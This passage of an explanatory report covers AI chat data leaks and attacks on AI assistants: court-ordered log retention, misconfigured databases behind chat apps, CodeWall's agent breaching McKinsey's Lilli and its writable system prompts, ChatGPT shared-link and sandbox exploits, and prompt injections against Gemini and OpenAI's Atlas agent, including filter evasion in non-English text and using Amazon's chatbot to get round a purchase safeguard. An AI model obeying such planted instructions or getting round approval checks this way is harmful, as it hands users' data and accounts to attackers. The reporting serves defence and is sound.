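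The two sides later agreed to end the duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), signed in October, allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to a list of websites the publishers had identified, wherever those users were.

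OpenAI says the remaining store holds data from April to September 2025. The range probably starts before the order because chats that users deleted in April had not yet been erased when the order came in May. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the store and that the company was not giving the data to the publishers or the court at that time.

Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, describes an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order existed. The publishers had first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had proposed 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI instead offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

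Stein rejected this on 5 January 2026. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) summarises the reasoning. OpenAI's defence is fair use, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals in the market, so even conversations that copy nothing can be relevant. The court accepted that users have a sincere interest in privacy, but decided that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order on how the parties handle the evidence protected them sufficiently. It also noted that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the police tap.

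In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles.

The parties still disagree about the deletions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could search them. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search the logs. A sanction could prevent OpenAI from using the 20-million-chat sample in its own defence. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*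 (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the publishers were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide issues without a trial. OpenAI has quoted 20 supporting briefs from outsiders, including one from the US government.

### The open bucket at 302.ai

A court can order a provider to keep a copy, but the customer at least knows that the provider has one. When a reseller is involved, a customer's own customers may not know that the copy exists. Univerads Technology Limited, a Hong Kong company, develops 302.ai, an aggregator that gives users access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through one account.

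On 2 August 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found a 302.ai storage bucket that anyone on the internet could open. A bucket is a large folder on a cloud service, in this case Microsoft's Azure, and the folder's owner decides who can read it. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes. Nearly all of that volume was images, video and audio.

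The more than 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1 percent of the files but were probably the most sensitive part. They recorded prompts, answers, times, the model used and the cost. Some contained birth dates, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. There were also more than 26,000 compressed archives of conversations, some with users' attachments, and many other documents, some of which looked private.

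Some of the logs came from a well-known sex doll maker's customer support chatbot. The chatbot's users have an obvious reason to want privacy, and they may never have heard of 302.ai.

Cybernews notified 302.ai on 11 August and found the bucket closed on 8 September. It found no evidence that anyone malicious had opened or copied the files, but warned that others could have found them as its own team had. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* calls the company's response prompt, but the fix took up to four weeks. TechRadar also notes that nobody outside the company knows how long the bucket had been open before August. 302.ai had not answered Cybernews's questions when the report came out.

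When a customer gives the manufacturer's chatbot a delivery address, the message goes to the manufacturer, then to 302.ai, and then to whichever provider runs the chosen model. Each company can keep a copy, and each makes promises only to whoever sent it the message.

| Copy | Who holds it | Which promise covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Support conversation | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's privacy notice to the customer |
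| Chat log with the prompt, answer, model and cost | 302.ai, in its Azure bucket | 302.ai's terms with the manufacturer |
| Abuse log and any stored responses | Model provider | Provider's API terms with 302.ai |

The open bucket was at 302.ai, in the middle of this chain. If the model was from OpenAI, OpenAI might have deleted its copy after 30 days while the copy at 302.ai remained readable. A zero-retention agreement between 302.ai and the provider would have removed only the provider's copy. The manufacturer could truthfully have told its customers that the model's provider doesn't train on their messages, but that would not have made the messages any less exposed.

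A company that uses a reseller needs the reseller's own retention period in writing and a way to delete the logs the reseller keeps. It could also remove names and addresses from messages before sending them to the reseller. If looking up an order requires an address, the company's own server can do the lookup and send the model only the result.

### The Mixpanel theft

Retention promises mostly cover prompts and answers. Providers also have information about the developers who use their APIs, and may share it with suppliers. In November 2025, an attacker stole some of OpenAI's developer information from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study how people navigated its website for API customers.

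Mixpanel blamed a text-message phishing campaign that it detected on 8 November, according to AllThings.How's *OpenAI severs Mixpanel over breach that exposed API user data*. The attacker exported a set of customer data, so this was a theft, unlike the exposure at 302.ai. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on 25 November, and OpenAI published a notice the next day.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists the data the attacker may have obtained: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, the websites people had come from, and user and organisation IDs. The attacker got no prompts, answers, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI first described the victims as API users, then added in December that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in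 to the API website.

Zero-retention agreements don't cover account details, so one would not have helped these customers. The stolen list was useful for phishing because many of the people on it could probably create or copy API keys, which criminals can resell. An email with a developer's correct organisation ID looks more convincing than an ordinary fake. OpenAI warned customers about such messages and reminded them that it never asks for API keys by email, text or chat. It also stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers' security.

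## Open databases behind chat apps: Chat & Ask AI and McKinsey's Lilli

302.ai left customers' chats in an open storage bucket. Databases can leak chats too, and in early 2026 researchers reported such exposures at two chatbots. Chat & Ask AI is a phone app for the public, made by the Turkish company Codeway. Lilli is an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its own staff.

### The rule that keeps chats private

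Many chat apps are wrappers, which put a new interface on other companies' models. Chat & Ask AI let users choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies ran the models, but the app stored the conversations, as Knutsson (2026) explains in *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*.

A developer can build such an app with little code. Google's Firebase, a platform for making apps, supplies the sign-in system, the database and the file storage. The app on the phone can read the database directly, so the developer doesn't need a server to fetch each user's chats. Without that server, the developer has to write security rules that specify who may read what, and Google applies them to every request. In Firebase's *Basic Security Rules*, Google warns that these rules are "the only safeguard" against malicious users.

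Suppose the database keeps each person's chats under that person's user ID. A rule with the condition `request.auth != null` allows any request from someone who has signed in, so every user can read everyone's chats. A rule with the condition `request.auth.uid == userId` also requires the signed-in person's ID to match the ID on the chats, so users can read only their own. The app looks the same under either rule because it only ever requests the current user's chats. A developer who tests it by chatting normally won't notice that the first rule exposes other people's chats.

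Requiring people to sign in does little to keep strangers out if anyone can create an account. Anyone can extract the database's project ID and API key from the app. A stranger can then register as a user and use their own program to request other people's chats.

Google advises against the first rule but suggests it might be useful during development, and a developer can easily forget to replace it before launch. The second rule suits most chatbots, since usually only the user needs to read a conversation. Google Cloud's *Fix insecure rules* also describes a stricter setup in which the rules block every app and only the developer's server can access the database. The server then has to check each user's permissions.

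### Chat & Ask AI

An independent researcher who goes by Harry found that anyone could become an "authenticated" user of Chat & Ask AI and access its stored data, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. 404 Media says Firebase makes this easy by default. That is true of signing up, but a new database in locked mode denies everyone access, so Codeway, the app's developer, had probably loosened the rules or chosen open ones at the start.

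Other outlets describe a different setting. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that the rules were public and nobody needed a password. 404 Media's version is more likely, because its reporters had seen emails about the flaw. The difference matters because developers might think their own app is safe if it requires a login.

Harry told 404 Media that he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He copied and analysed a sample of a million messages and 60,000 users, or about one message in 300. Everything known about the contents comes from that sample, and the 300 million total is probably a count or an estimate.

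Harry's public list of leaking apps, Firehound, gave different totals. It listed 406 million exposed records from over 18 million users for Chat & Ask AI. About 380 million were messages, according to Cult of Mac's *Some AI apps leak loads of your data*. That is more messages from fewer users, and nobody has publicly reconciled the figures.

The database held each user's complete chat history, along with timestamps, the chosen model and its settings, and the name the user had given the chatbot. Some users had asked about suicide or for help with a suicide note, and others had asked how to make methamphetamine or hack apps. TechRadar's *Welcome to the ‘AI slop’ security crisis* also lists phone numbers and email addresses among the exposed data, but 404 Media's list does not include them. If the database did contain them, anyone who read it could have linked a question about suicide to the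 person who asked it.

Harry notified Codeway on 20 January 2026. The company fixed the flaw within hours in all its products, several of which shared it, according to Xakep's *Приватные чаты пользователей приложения Chat & Ask AI попали в открытый доступ* (2026). Codeway did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, The CyberWire reports. Nobody outside Codeway knows how long the database was open. Harry's sample is the only reported copy of the data, but others could have found the same flaw.

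The weakness was easy to find. Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, called it well known and said his company had built a scanner for it in 30 minutes with Claude. Harry may also have drawn attention to the app by listing it on Firehound. Firehound removes an app once its developer confirms a fix, so Chat & Ask AI was listed before Codeway had confirmed one. Harry restricted access to the data, but many entries disclosed how the database was organised, according to 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data*.

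Codeway's website had advertised SSL certificates and compliance with European privacy law, as DCOD's *Fuite massive* (2026) points out. SSL encrypts messages between the phone and the server, but it doesn't control who can access the database. Apple's review of new apps offered no protection either, because Apple apparently doesn't inspect the developer's database, according to heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*.

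### How many apps leak

Harry also built a tool that scans apps for the flaw and found it in 103 of 200 iOS apps, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). He hasn't explained how he picked the 200, so the result doesn't mean that half of all iOS apps leak. Firehound lists 198 apps, 196 of them leaking, but these figures are even weaker evidence about the average app because the list exists to name apps that leak.

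Larger surveys used different tests. Oude Reimer (2025), in *Tea continued*, looked for Firebase data that anyone could open without signing in. The program described in MrBruh's *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances* registered a dummy account wherever an app allowed it, so it could also detect the kind of rule 404 Media described. It requested only the number of entries in the "users" collection, to avoid reading anyone's data.

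SC Media reports that Cybernews examined Android apps that advertise AI features. In November 2026 the German security firm Crissy Field tested projects made with Lovable, a service that builds web applications from written descriptions. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that most of the projects with a database used Supabase, where row-level access rules serve the same purpose as Firebase's rules.

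| Survey | Sample | Found open |
|---|---|---|
| Harry, January 2026 | 200 iOS apps | 103 apps |
| Oude Reimer, September 2025 | About 1,200 popular mobile apps in three categories | About 150 Firebase services; an estimated 6% of apps leaked sensitive data |
| MrBruh, January 2026 | 800,000 Android apps with Firebase settings, from the 1.5 million most downloaded | 11,126 databases with 1.43 billion user records |
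| Cybernews, early 2026 | 38,630 Android AI apps | 285 Firebase databases |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 24,664 returned some records; 7,403 sites exposed email addresses |

MrBruh's result works out at 1.4 percent of the apps with Firebase settings, but the true share is probably higher because many of these apps use Firebase only for analytics, and the program missed any database that stored its users under another name. Crissy Field's 71 percent overstates the leaks, because a restaurant's menu or a shop's catalogue should be readable without a login. Email addresses, exposed on about a fifth of the sites, are better evidence of a mistake. None of the surveys measured how many chatbots expose conversations, and the 200,000 chat messages that Crissy Field found belonged to an online forum.

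Developers rarely fixed the problem when MrBruh emailed them. A month after 8,270 of the warnings arrived, owners had secured 228 databases. Willison (2024) reports that 24 percent of the owners contacted after a similar 2024 scan of about 900 applications had shipped a fix.

Google closed MrBruh's report as "intended behavior", the same answer it first gave about Gemini keys, and declined to make any immediate changes. It argued that it can't tell whether a customer meant to make data public, which is true of the menu and the catalogue. Google emails developers every week about rules that open a database to everyone or to any signed-in user, but MrBruh found that its control panel warned only about the first kind. Google confirmed this and said it was considering a warning for the second.

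Criminals look for open databases. SC Media reports that some of the 285 that Cybernews found showed signs of an earlier break-in. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* puts the number of compromised databases in the hundreds.

Correct database rules also can't protect copies of the chats stored elsewhere. In August 2025 Cybernews found an unprotected server that carried messages between users and their AI companions in two apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. *Dirty little secrets between 400K+ users and their AI companions exposed* reports that the server held more than 43 million messages from over 400,000 users. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* reports that Vyro AI, which makes the chatbot Chatly, exposed a log containing two to seven days of prompts and login tokens. Someone who copied a token could have opened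 that user's whole chat history, including conversations much older than the log.

### The way into Lilli

McKinsey introduced Lilli in 2023, and its consultants use it to analyse documents and search decades of the firm's research. Staff reached Lilli's database through a server-side API, rather than directly as users of Chat & Ask AI did. On 28 February 2026 an AI agent run by the security startup CodeWall got through that API without a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the steps.

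The agent first found the API's documentation on the open internet. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where the API accepts particular requests. Most required a login, but 22 did not, and one of the 22 wrote users' search queries to the database.

A request to this endpoint consisted of names and values, like the labels and entries on a form. Lilli's developers had protected the values with parameterised queries, so the database could not run them as commands. But the software copied the names directly into the SQL command. The names normally come from the company's own code, which may be why nobody considered that an attacker could change them. When the agent altered them, the database's error messages revealed part of the command. After 15 rounds of trial and error, the agent received live data.

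CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the whole attack took two hours and $20 of model use, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall tried a widely used scanner, which also missed it. Kiledjian (2026) notes in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* that most tools test the values in a request but not the names.

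CodeWall reports that the database contained 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages of research prepared for retrieval. It also reports that Lilli receives more than 500,000 prompts a month. That rate would produce roughly 15 million prompts in two and a half years, so the 46.5 million messages probably also include Lilli's answers and perhaps automatic messages.

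CodeWall says the 728,000 files it lists had sensitive names and that anyone who knew where to look could download them, though it doesn't report opening any. But a person close to McKinsey said the files were stored separately and "never at risk", according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

This attack did not involve deceiving Lilli's model. Security researchers Rehme, Piontek and Marx, who tested a company assistant after reading about Lilli, write that the worst flaws in such assistants are often in the surrounding infrastructure.

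### Rewriting the system prompt

The flaw let the agent change the database as well as read it, and McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in it. CodeWall counted 95 sets of prompts and model settings. It says an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single request, without changing Lilli's code, but it doesn't report changing any prompts itself.

An application that stores its system prompt this way loads it for each conversation, so one change would affect every employee who used that prompt. A forged chat history or a planted review reaches fewer people. The model would also treat the altered prompt as the developer's instructions, so its training to prioritize system messages would help the attacker.

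CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have made Lilli slightly distort financial models or recommendations. Consultants would probably have trusted the results because they came from their firm's own tool. An attacker could also have removed the instructions that protect internal data, or had Lilli slip confidential details into text that consultants might paste into a client's document. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) calls writable system prompts an overlooked risk for companies.

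CodeWall claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because a company may log changes to its database or keep earlier versions of each prompt. An investigator who checked those records could see what had changed. He recommends version records, monitoring and checks that a prompt hasn't been altered.

McKinsey could have limited the unprotected endpoint's database account to saving search queries, which was all the endpoint had to do. The same flaw would then not have let anyone rewrite a prompt or read the chats. McKinsey could also have kept the prompts with Lilli's code, where a colleague normally reviews each change before it takes effect.

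### What CodeWall took

On 2 March, McKinsey replied to CodeWall's email and closed the unprotected endpoints. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published on 11 March, confirms the vulnerability. McKinsey wrote that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information.

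CodeWall wrote that its agent had "full read and write access" to the database. Kiledjian mainly criticizes CodeWall for blurring the difference between data the agent could have reached, data it read and data it took. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of the totals, which the agent may have obtained by counting rows without reading them.

The two companies' statements can both be true. CodeWall says it limited its access to what it needed to confirm the flaws, and told the Financial Times that the agent stopped trying to access files once it had found them. The agent received some real data, including an employee's identifier and, according to CodeWall, individual employees' search histories. McKinsey's denial covers only client information. A search history could mention a client, but neither company has published enough detail to show whether any did. Nobody has reported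 a theft by criminals.

Kiledjian also thinks CodeWall published too soon. Its post came nine days after the discovery, which left little time to establish whether anyone else had used the flaw earlier. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey had proofread and amended the post and agreed to the publication date, which weakens this objection.

It is less clear whether CodeWall had permission. McKinsey has a public policy for researchers who report flaws, and Price said he considered it explicit authorisation. Kiledjian replies that such a policy doesn't automatically allow someone to explore a live database, and that nobody has confirmed whether it covered Lilli. CodeWall advertised that its agent had suggested McKinsey as a target by itself, but Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to look for high-profile organisations with disclosure policies, so he had largely decided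 the kind of target. CodeWall, which had no employees besides Price, sells automated attack testing, and The Decoder describes the hack as its calling card.

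## Content passed between chatbots: ChatGPT shared links and Gemini notifications

Researchers reached the chats at Chat & Ask AI and Lilli through a database, but users can also publish a chat on purpose. In ChatGPT, they do this with a shared link, a web address that lets anyone who has it read a copy of the conversation. A reader who continues the conversation gets a new one in their own account, and this new conversation isn't shared by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. The chatbot's answers to the first user then become part of the context for the reader's questions.

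Colleagues who use ChatGPT Business can also share scheduled tasks, which are instructions that ChatGPT carries out at set times. A shared task leaves out its creator's chat history, saved memories and credentials for connected apps. This protects the creator, but ChatGPT will follow someone else's instructions in the recipient's account. Only members of the same workspace can open a task link created there, so the creator should at least be a colleague.

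### Shared chats in search results

For a short time in 2025, ChatGPT offered a checkbox that let search engines list a shared conversation. At the end of July, people noticed that a Google search could find thousands of these chats, including some with medical details and other personal information. Many users had apparently meant to share their chats with only a few people.

On 31 July Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, announced that the company was removing the checkbox. He called it a short-lived experiment and pointed out that users had to choose the option for each chat, but conceded that it made accidental sharing too easy. OpenAI also worked to remove the pages from search results. Days later, 404 Media reported that a researcher had copied nearly 100,000 of the conversations. OpenAI couldn't recall those copies, and anyone with the original link to a chat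 could still read it until its owner deleted the link.

People still share chats that contain private details. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) examined 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini and found privacy risks in 8,131 (8 percent). A language model classified the conversations, so the count depends on how accurately it classified them. The proportion could be higher in unshared chats.

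eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes a campaign that used ChatGPT's shared pages to deceive people. The company Push Security disclosed it on 29 May 2026 and named it LLMShare. Malicious adverts led to a shared page on ChatGPT's real website, so checking the web address would have reassured a careful visitor. The page looked like a notice that heavy traffic had caused an outage, and it urged visitors to download a desktop app from a site the attackers controlled. The attackers didn't need a security flaw, because ChatGPT let users publish pages with their own layout.

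### A link that opened private chats

In October 2026 the security company Parameter Labs showed that opening a shared ChatGPT conversation could expose all of a user's own private conversations. The attack combined two ordinary ChatGPT features, a preview and a graph.

ChatGPT can preview a web page written in HTML. The page may contain any code, so ChatGPT runs it in a sandbox, in this case a frame at a separate web address that the browser isolates from the rest of the ChatGPT page. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* explains that two frames can still exchange messages, but that this is safe only if the receiver checks who sent them.

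The researchers' conversation also contained an interactive graph. To draw it, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a software library with an on-screen keyboard for formulas, into its main page. The keyboard accepted messages from any sender and inserted any HTML they contained into the page. Code in the preview could therefore send the keyboard HTML that the victim's browser treated as part of ChatGPT's own website. The researchers also bypassed the site's content security policy, which limits what code the browser may run.

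This was cross-site scripting, the same kind of flaw as in Eurostar's chatbot. The Eurostar researcher had shown it only in his own chat, but here a shared link delivered the code to other people. The code ran with the victim's login, so it could list the victim's conversations, open ones the victim had never shared, and send parts of them to an outside server. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) reports that it could also act in the victim's name through ChatGPT's internal interfaces, which Parameter described as taking over the account.

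In the first version, the victim had to click the preview button. The researchers then found a way to start the preview automatically, so the victim only had to open the link.

Parameter reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its priority from P2 to P1 on 21 October and blocked the attack on 26 October. Parameter published its report two days later. The makers of MathLive changed the keyboard's default settings on 31 October, which should protect other websites that use it. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна notes that OpenAI fixed the flaw on the server, so users didn't have to install anything.

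OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison thought might be low given how much an attacker could have reached. Parameter tested the attack only between its own accounts and found no evidence that anyone had used it against real users.

Several news sites advised readers to review their old shared links. That can prevent an accidental disclosure, but menow.fr's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* points out that it would not have stopped this attack, which relied on a link the victim received. РБК-Україна also suggested opening links from strangers in a private browser tab without logging in. This is more useful, because the attacker's code would then have had no account to read.

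### What Lockdown Mode blocks

A week after Parameter's report, news sites described a way around Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. Check Point, the security company that found this flaw, told The Hacker News that it and Parameter's were separate vulnerabilities in the same component, the HTML preview (*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). The dates support this, because OpenAI fixed the Lockdown Mode flaw on 18 September, a month before Parameter reported its own.

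OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode in February, first for organisations, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting is meant to keep data from leaving a conversation after a prompt injection. An instruction planted in an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort the answer, but ChatGPT has fewer ways to send data out.

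With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so it can't request an address that an attacker has filled with private data. It also doesn't fetch images from the web, so image addresses can't be used to leak data either. Deep Research, which compiles long reports from the web, and agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites, don't work.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't change whether people can share conversations or whether OpenAI may train on them, and it doesn't restrict the network access of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. In company-managed workspaces, connected apps can stay available, and the administrator has to decide which are safe. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything where an attacker could read it.

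Check Point's attack used pop-up windows. ChatGPT stopped a previewed page from opening one directly, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups and let them run outside the sandbox. Alexey Bukhteyev, the Check Point researcher who found the flaw, put another frame inside the page. ChatGPT had not disabled the function for opening windows in that frame, so the page could open a pop-up that Lockdown Mode no longer restricted.

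The victim had to start a conversation with a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and publish. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, the pop-up then opened without a click and sent the victim's messages to the attacker's server, with no visible sign on the screen. An attacker could also have used the window to show a fake ChatGPT update containing malware, but the victim would have had to click to download it. OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions that caused the problem, and Check Point confirmed that its method no longer worked.

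TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* says in its headline that the researchers gained access to the entire chat history, which fits Parameter's flaw better. Clubic describes the theft of messages the victim exchanged with the malicious GPT, and Check Point told The Hacker News that the takeover flaw was the one that let an attacker send requests to ChatGPT as the victim.

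Lockdown Mode probably would not have stopped Parameter's attack either. It leaves shared conversations available, and HTML previews still ran with the setting on in Check Point's test. Parameter's code also sent the data from the victim's browser without the model using any of the blocked tools.

### Notes left in a shared software store

Bukhteyev had also found a way for two ChatGPT accounts to exchange data inside OpenAI's systems. Check Point Research published the finding on 8 September 2026 as *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*.

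ChatGPT runs code for each user in a container, a closed environment with no direct access to the internet or to other users' containers. Because the code sometimes needs extra software, OpenAI let all containers fetch packages from one internal store, which ran on JFrog Artifactory. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could also attach text to an item in this store, where a container belonging to any other account could read it. If the text was too long for one entry, the researchers split it up and reassembled it in the receiving container.

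The attacker first had to get a short instruction into the victim's conversation, for example through a prompt the victim copied or a shared chat the victim continued. Following that instruction, ChatGPT checked the store while preparing its next reply, found the attacker's main instructions there, carried them out with the victim's permissions and left the results in the store. The victim received a normal answer to their question, and the attacker collected the results from another ChatGPT account.

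In Check Point's test, the victim's account had a Gmail connector. ChatGPT fetched email data through it and passed the data to the attacker's session during a single reply. Other connectors, such as Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub, would have given the attacker access to more data. Without any connector, the attacker could have taken only what the victim had told ChatGPT.

TechRadar's headline leaves out that the attack worked only on someone who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT and brought the attacker's text into a conversation. Still, the isolation failed at a point the user could neither see nor configure. A filter that looked only for requests from the victim's session to outside websites would also have missed the leak, because the data didn't have to travel that way.

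Check Point reported the flaw, and OpenAI confirmed that it had taken that store out of service. TechRadar mentions no theft from real users. Check Point warns that other companies' assistants may share internal services in the same way, but TechRadar names no other product where the researchers confirmed this.

### Phone notifications that Gemini reads aloud

On Android, Google's Gemini assistant can read notifications to the user, including messages from many apps, which is useful while driving. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, the security company SafeBreach controlled Gemini through planted calendar invitations, and Google strengthened its defences in response. SafeBreach's later *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by Or Yair, describes how a message from WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or another messaging app could get past those defences.

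The attacker needed to get a notification onto the victim's phone, and the victim had to ask Gemini to read the notifications. The victim didn't have to install anything or open the message. Gemini added the notification's text to its context, including any instructions.

An outside app needs an administrator's approval to search Slack, but this route bypasses that approval. Employees' phones may pass Slack messages to an outside assistant even if their employer has approved none for Slack.

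Yair could change what Gemini said using only a planted message. In one example, Gemini announced a message from the victim's manager asking the victim to upload research documentation to a Google Drive folder, although the manager had sent nothing. A driver who only hears the message can't easily check it. The attacker didn't need to know a name, because the planted message could include an instruction to use a real sender's name from the other notifications.

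Making Gemini act was harder. In the earlier research, SafeBreach had planted an instruction that took effect only when the user later said something harmless, such as "thanks". Google had since blocked this, and Gemini refused every time. But Yair noticed that Gemini would open a smart window if it had just asked whether to and the user had said yes. He inferred that Google's check compared Gemini's last question with the user's reply.

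He therefore had Gemini ask two questions at once. The one about the window was in a language the victim didn't understand, or in the text of a link, which Gemini displayed on the screen but didn't read aloud. The other was an ordinary question in English, such as whether that was everything. The victim answered yes to that, and the software treated the yes as permission to open the window.

Human approval had failed at ServiceNow because the attacker could send the approval himself. In this attack, the real user gave the approval, but was answering a different question. Yair calls this method "Fake Context Alignment".

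The same trick worked with other tools. Gemini opened a web address that redirected the phone to the Zoom app, which joined a meeting and began streaming the victim's video. For this demonstration, the researchers changed settings on the test phone so that SafeBreach's domain led to their server. A real attacker would need a website that Google's Safe Browsing service already classifies as safe, which Yair says isn't hard to get.

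Some effects could outlast the conversation. Yair had Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task to read out recent messages at 8 pm. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's Google account, so a message sent to their phone could also affect Gemini on their tablet, computer or smart speaker.

SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025. On 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. SafeBreach waited until June 2026 to publish, and The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside the tests.

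SafeBreach gives no success rates for the attacks that worked, so it isn't clear how often a real attempt would have succeeded before the repair. Yair doubts that such repairs are enough while a single model handles both the conversation with the user and the instructions behind it. His result is some evidence for this, since he got past a defence that Google had built against his team's previous attack. However, because of that defence, his attack needed the victim to say yes aloud.

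### A browser agent that asked Amazon's chatbot

Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI released in October 2025, had a built-in agent that could read pages and click buttons for the user. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website's code from reading or controlling another website. An agent can bypass this separation by reading a page on one site and then acting on another where the user is logged in.

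Zenity, which had earlier tested the Copilot Studio replica, reported more than 20 security problems in browser agents from five companies. Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser the company had tested. OpenAI had blocked some kinds of pages and required confirmation for sensitive actions. The researchers found other products easier to attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, when a user asked Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome to summarize recent mail, hidden text in an email made the extension copy the user's inbox to an attacker's server.

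The researchers attacked Atlas by planting a comment under a post on X. A user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter mentioned there, and the comment led it to a page with hidden instructions. The agent then opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp account and sent a phishing message to every contact. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that the message invited the contacts to sign up for the same newsletter, so the attack could have spread to any who also used Atlas.

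The researchers wrote the instructions in a language other than English because they had found that Atlas's filters caught only threats in English. In them, they also claimed that the agent was in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users. The central technique, which Zenity calls "intent collision", mixes the attacker's instructions with the user's real request so that the agent treats both as one task.

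In another test, a similar comment sent Atlas to Amazon, where the user was also logged in. Atlas put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards kept it from pressing the button that completes a purchase, so it asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, to place the order, and Rufus did.

OpenAI had guarded the button for buying on the page, but a purchase could also be made by typing a sentence into a chat window. A safeguard that recognises a purchase by the button will miss one made this way. The problem grows as more shops, banks and airlines add chatbots that can act on a customer's account, because a browser agent can reach each of them through a text box.

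Zenity told OpenAI about its findings in January 2026. SecurityWeek reported in August that the issues remained unpatched and had no easy patch, because this kind of browser is meant to read pages and act on them. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections covered browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. Both accounts could be accurate if the updates stopped some attacks without removing the agent's ability to act across sites. OpenAI had already decided to move Atlas's browsing features to a Chrome extension and the desktop app, and to discontinue Atlas on 9 August, days after Zenity presented the research at Black Hat.

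Rufus completed the purchase in response to an ordinary request, without any planted instruction or other manipulation. The request came from a customer's logged-in account and concerned a tablet already in the cart, and Rufus had no sign that the customer hadn't written it.

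## Which safeguards would have stopped each attack

A confirmation on the customer's phone would probably have stopped the order that OpenAI's Atlas browser placed through Amazon's chatbot, but it would also have interrupted every honest customer. Most of the safeguards against these attacks involve a similar trade-off.

### How each safeguard works and what it costs

If an assistant acts with the user's own permissions, each connected system blocks any request it would block from that user. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. The drawback is that employees have to connect their own accounts, and the agent can't easily work for a whole team.

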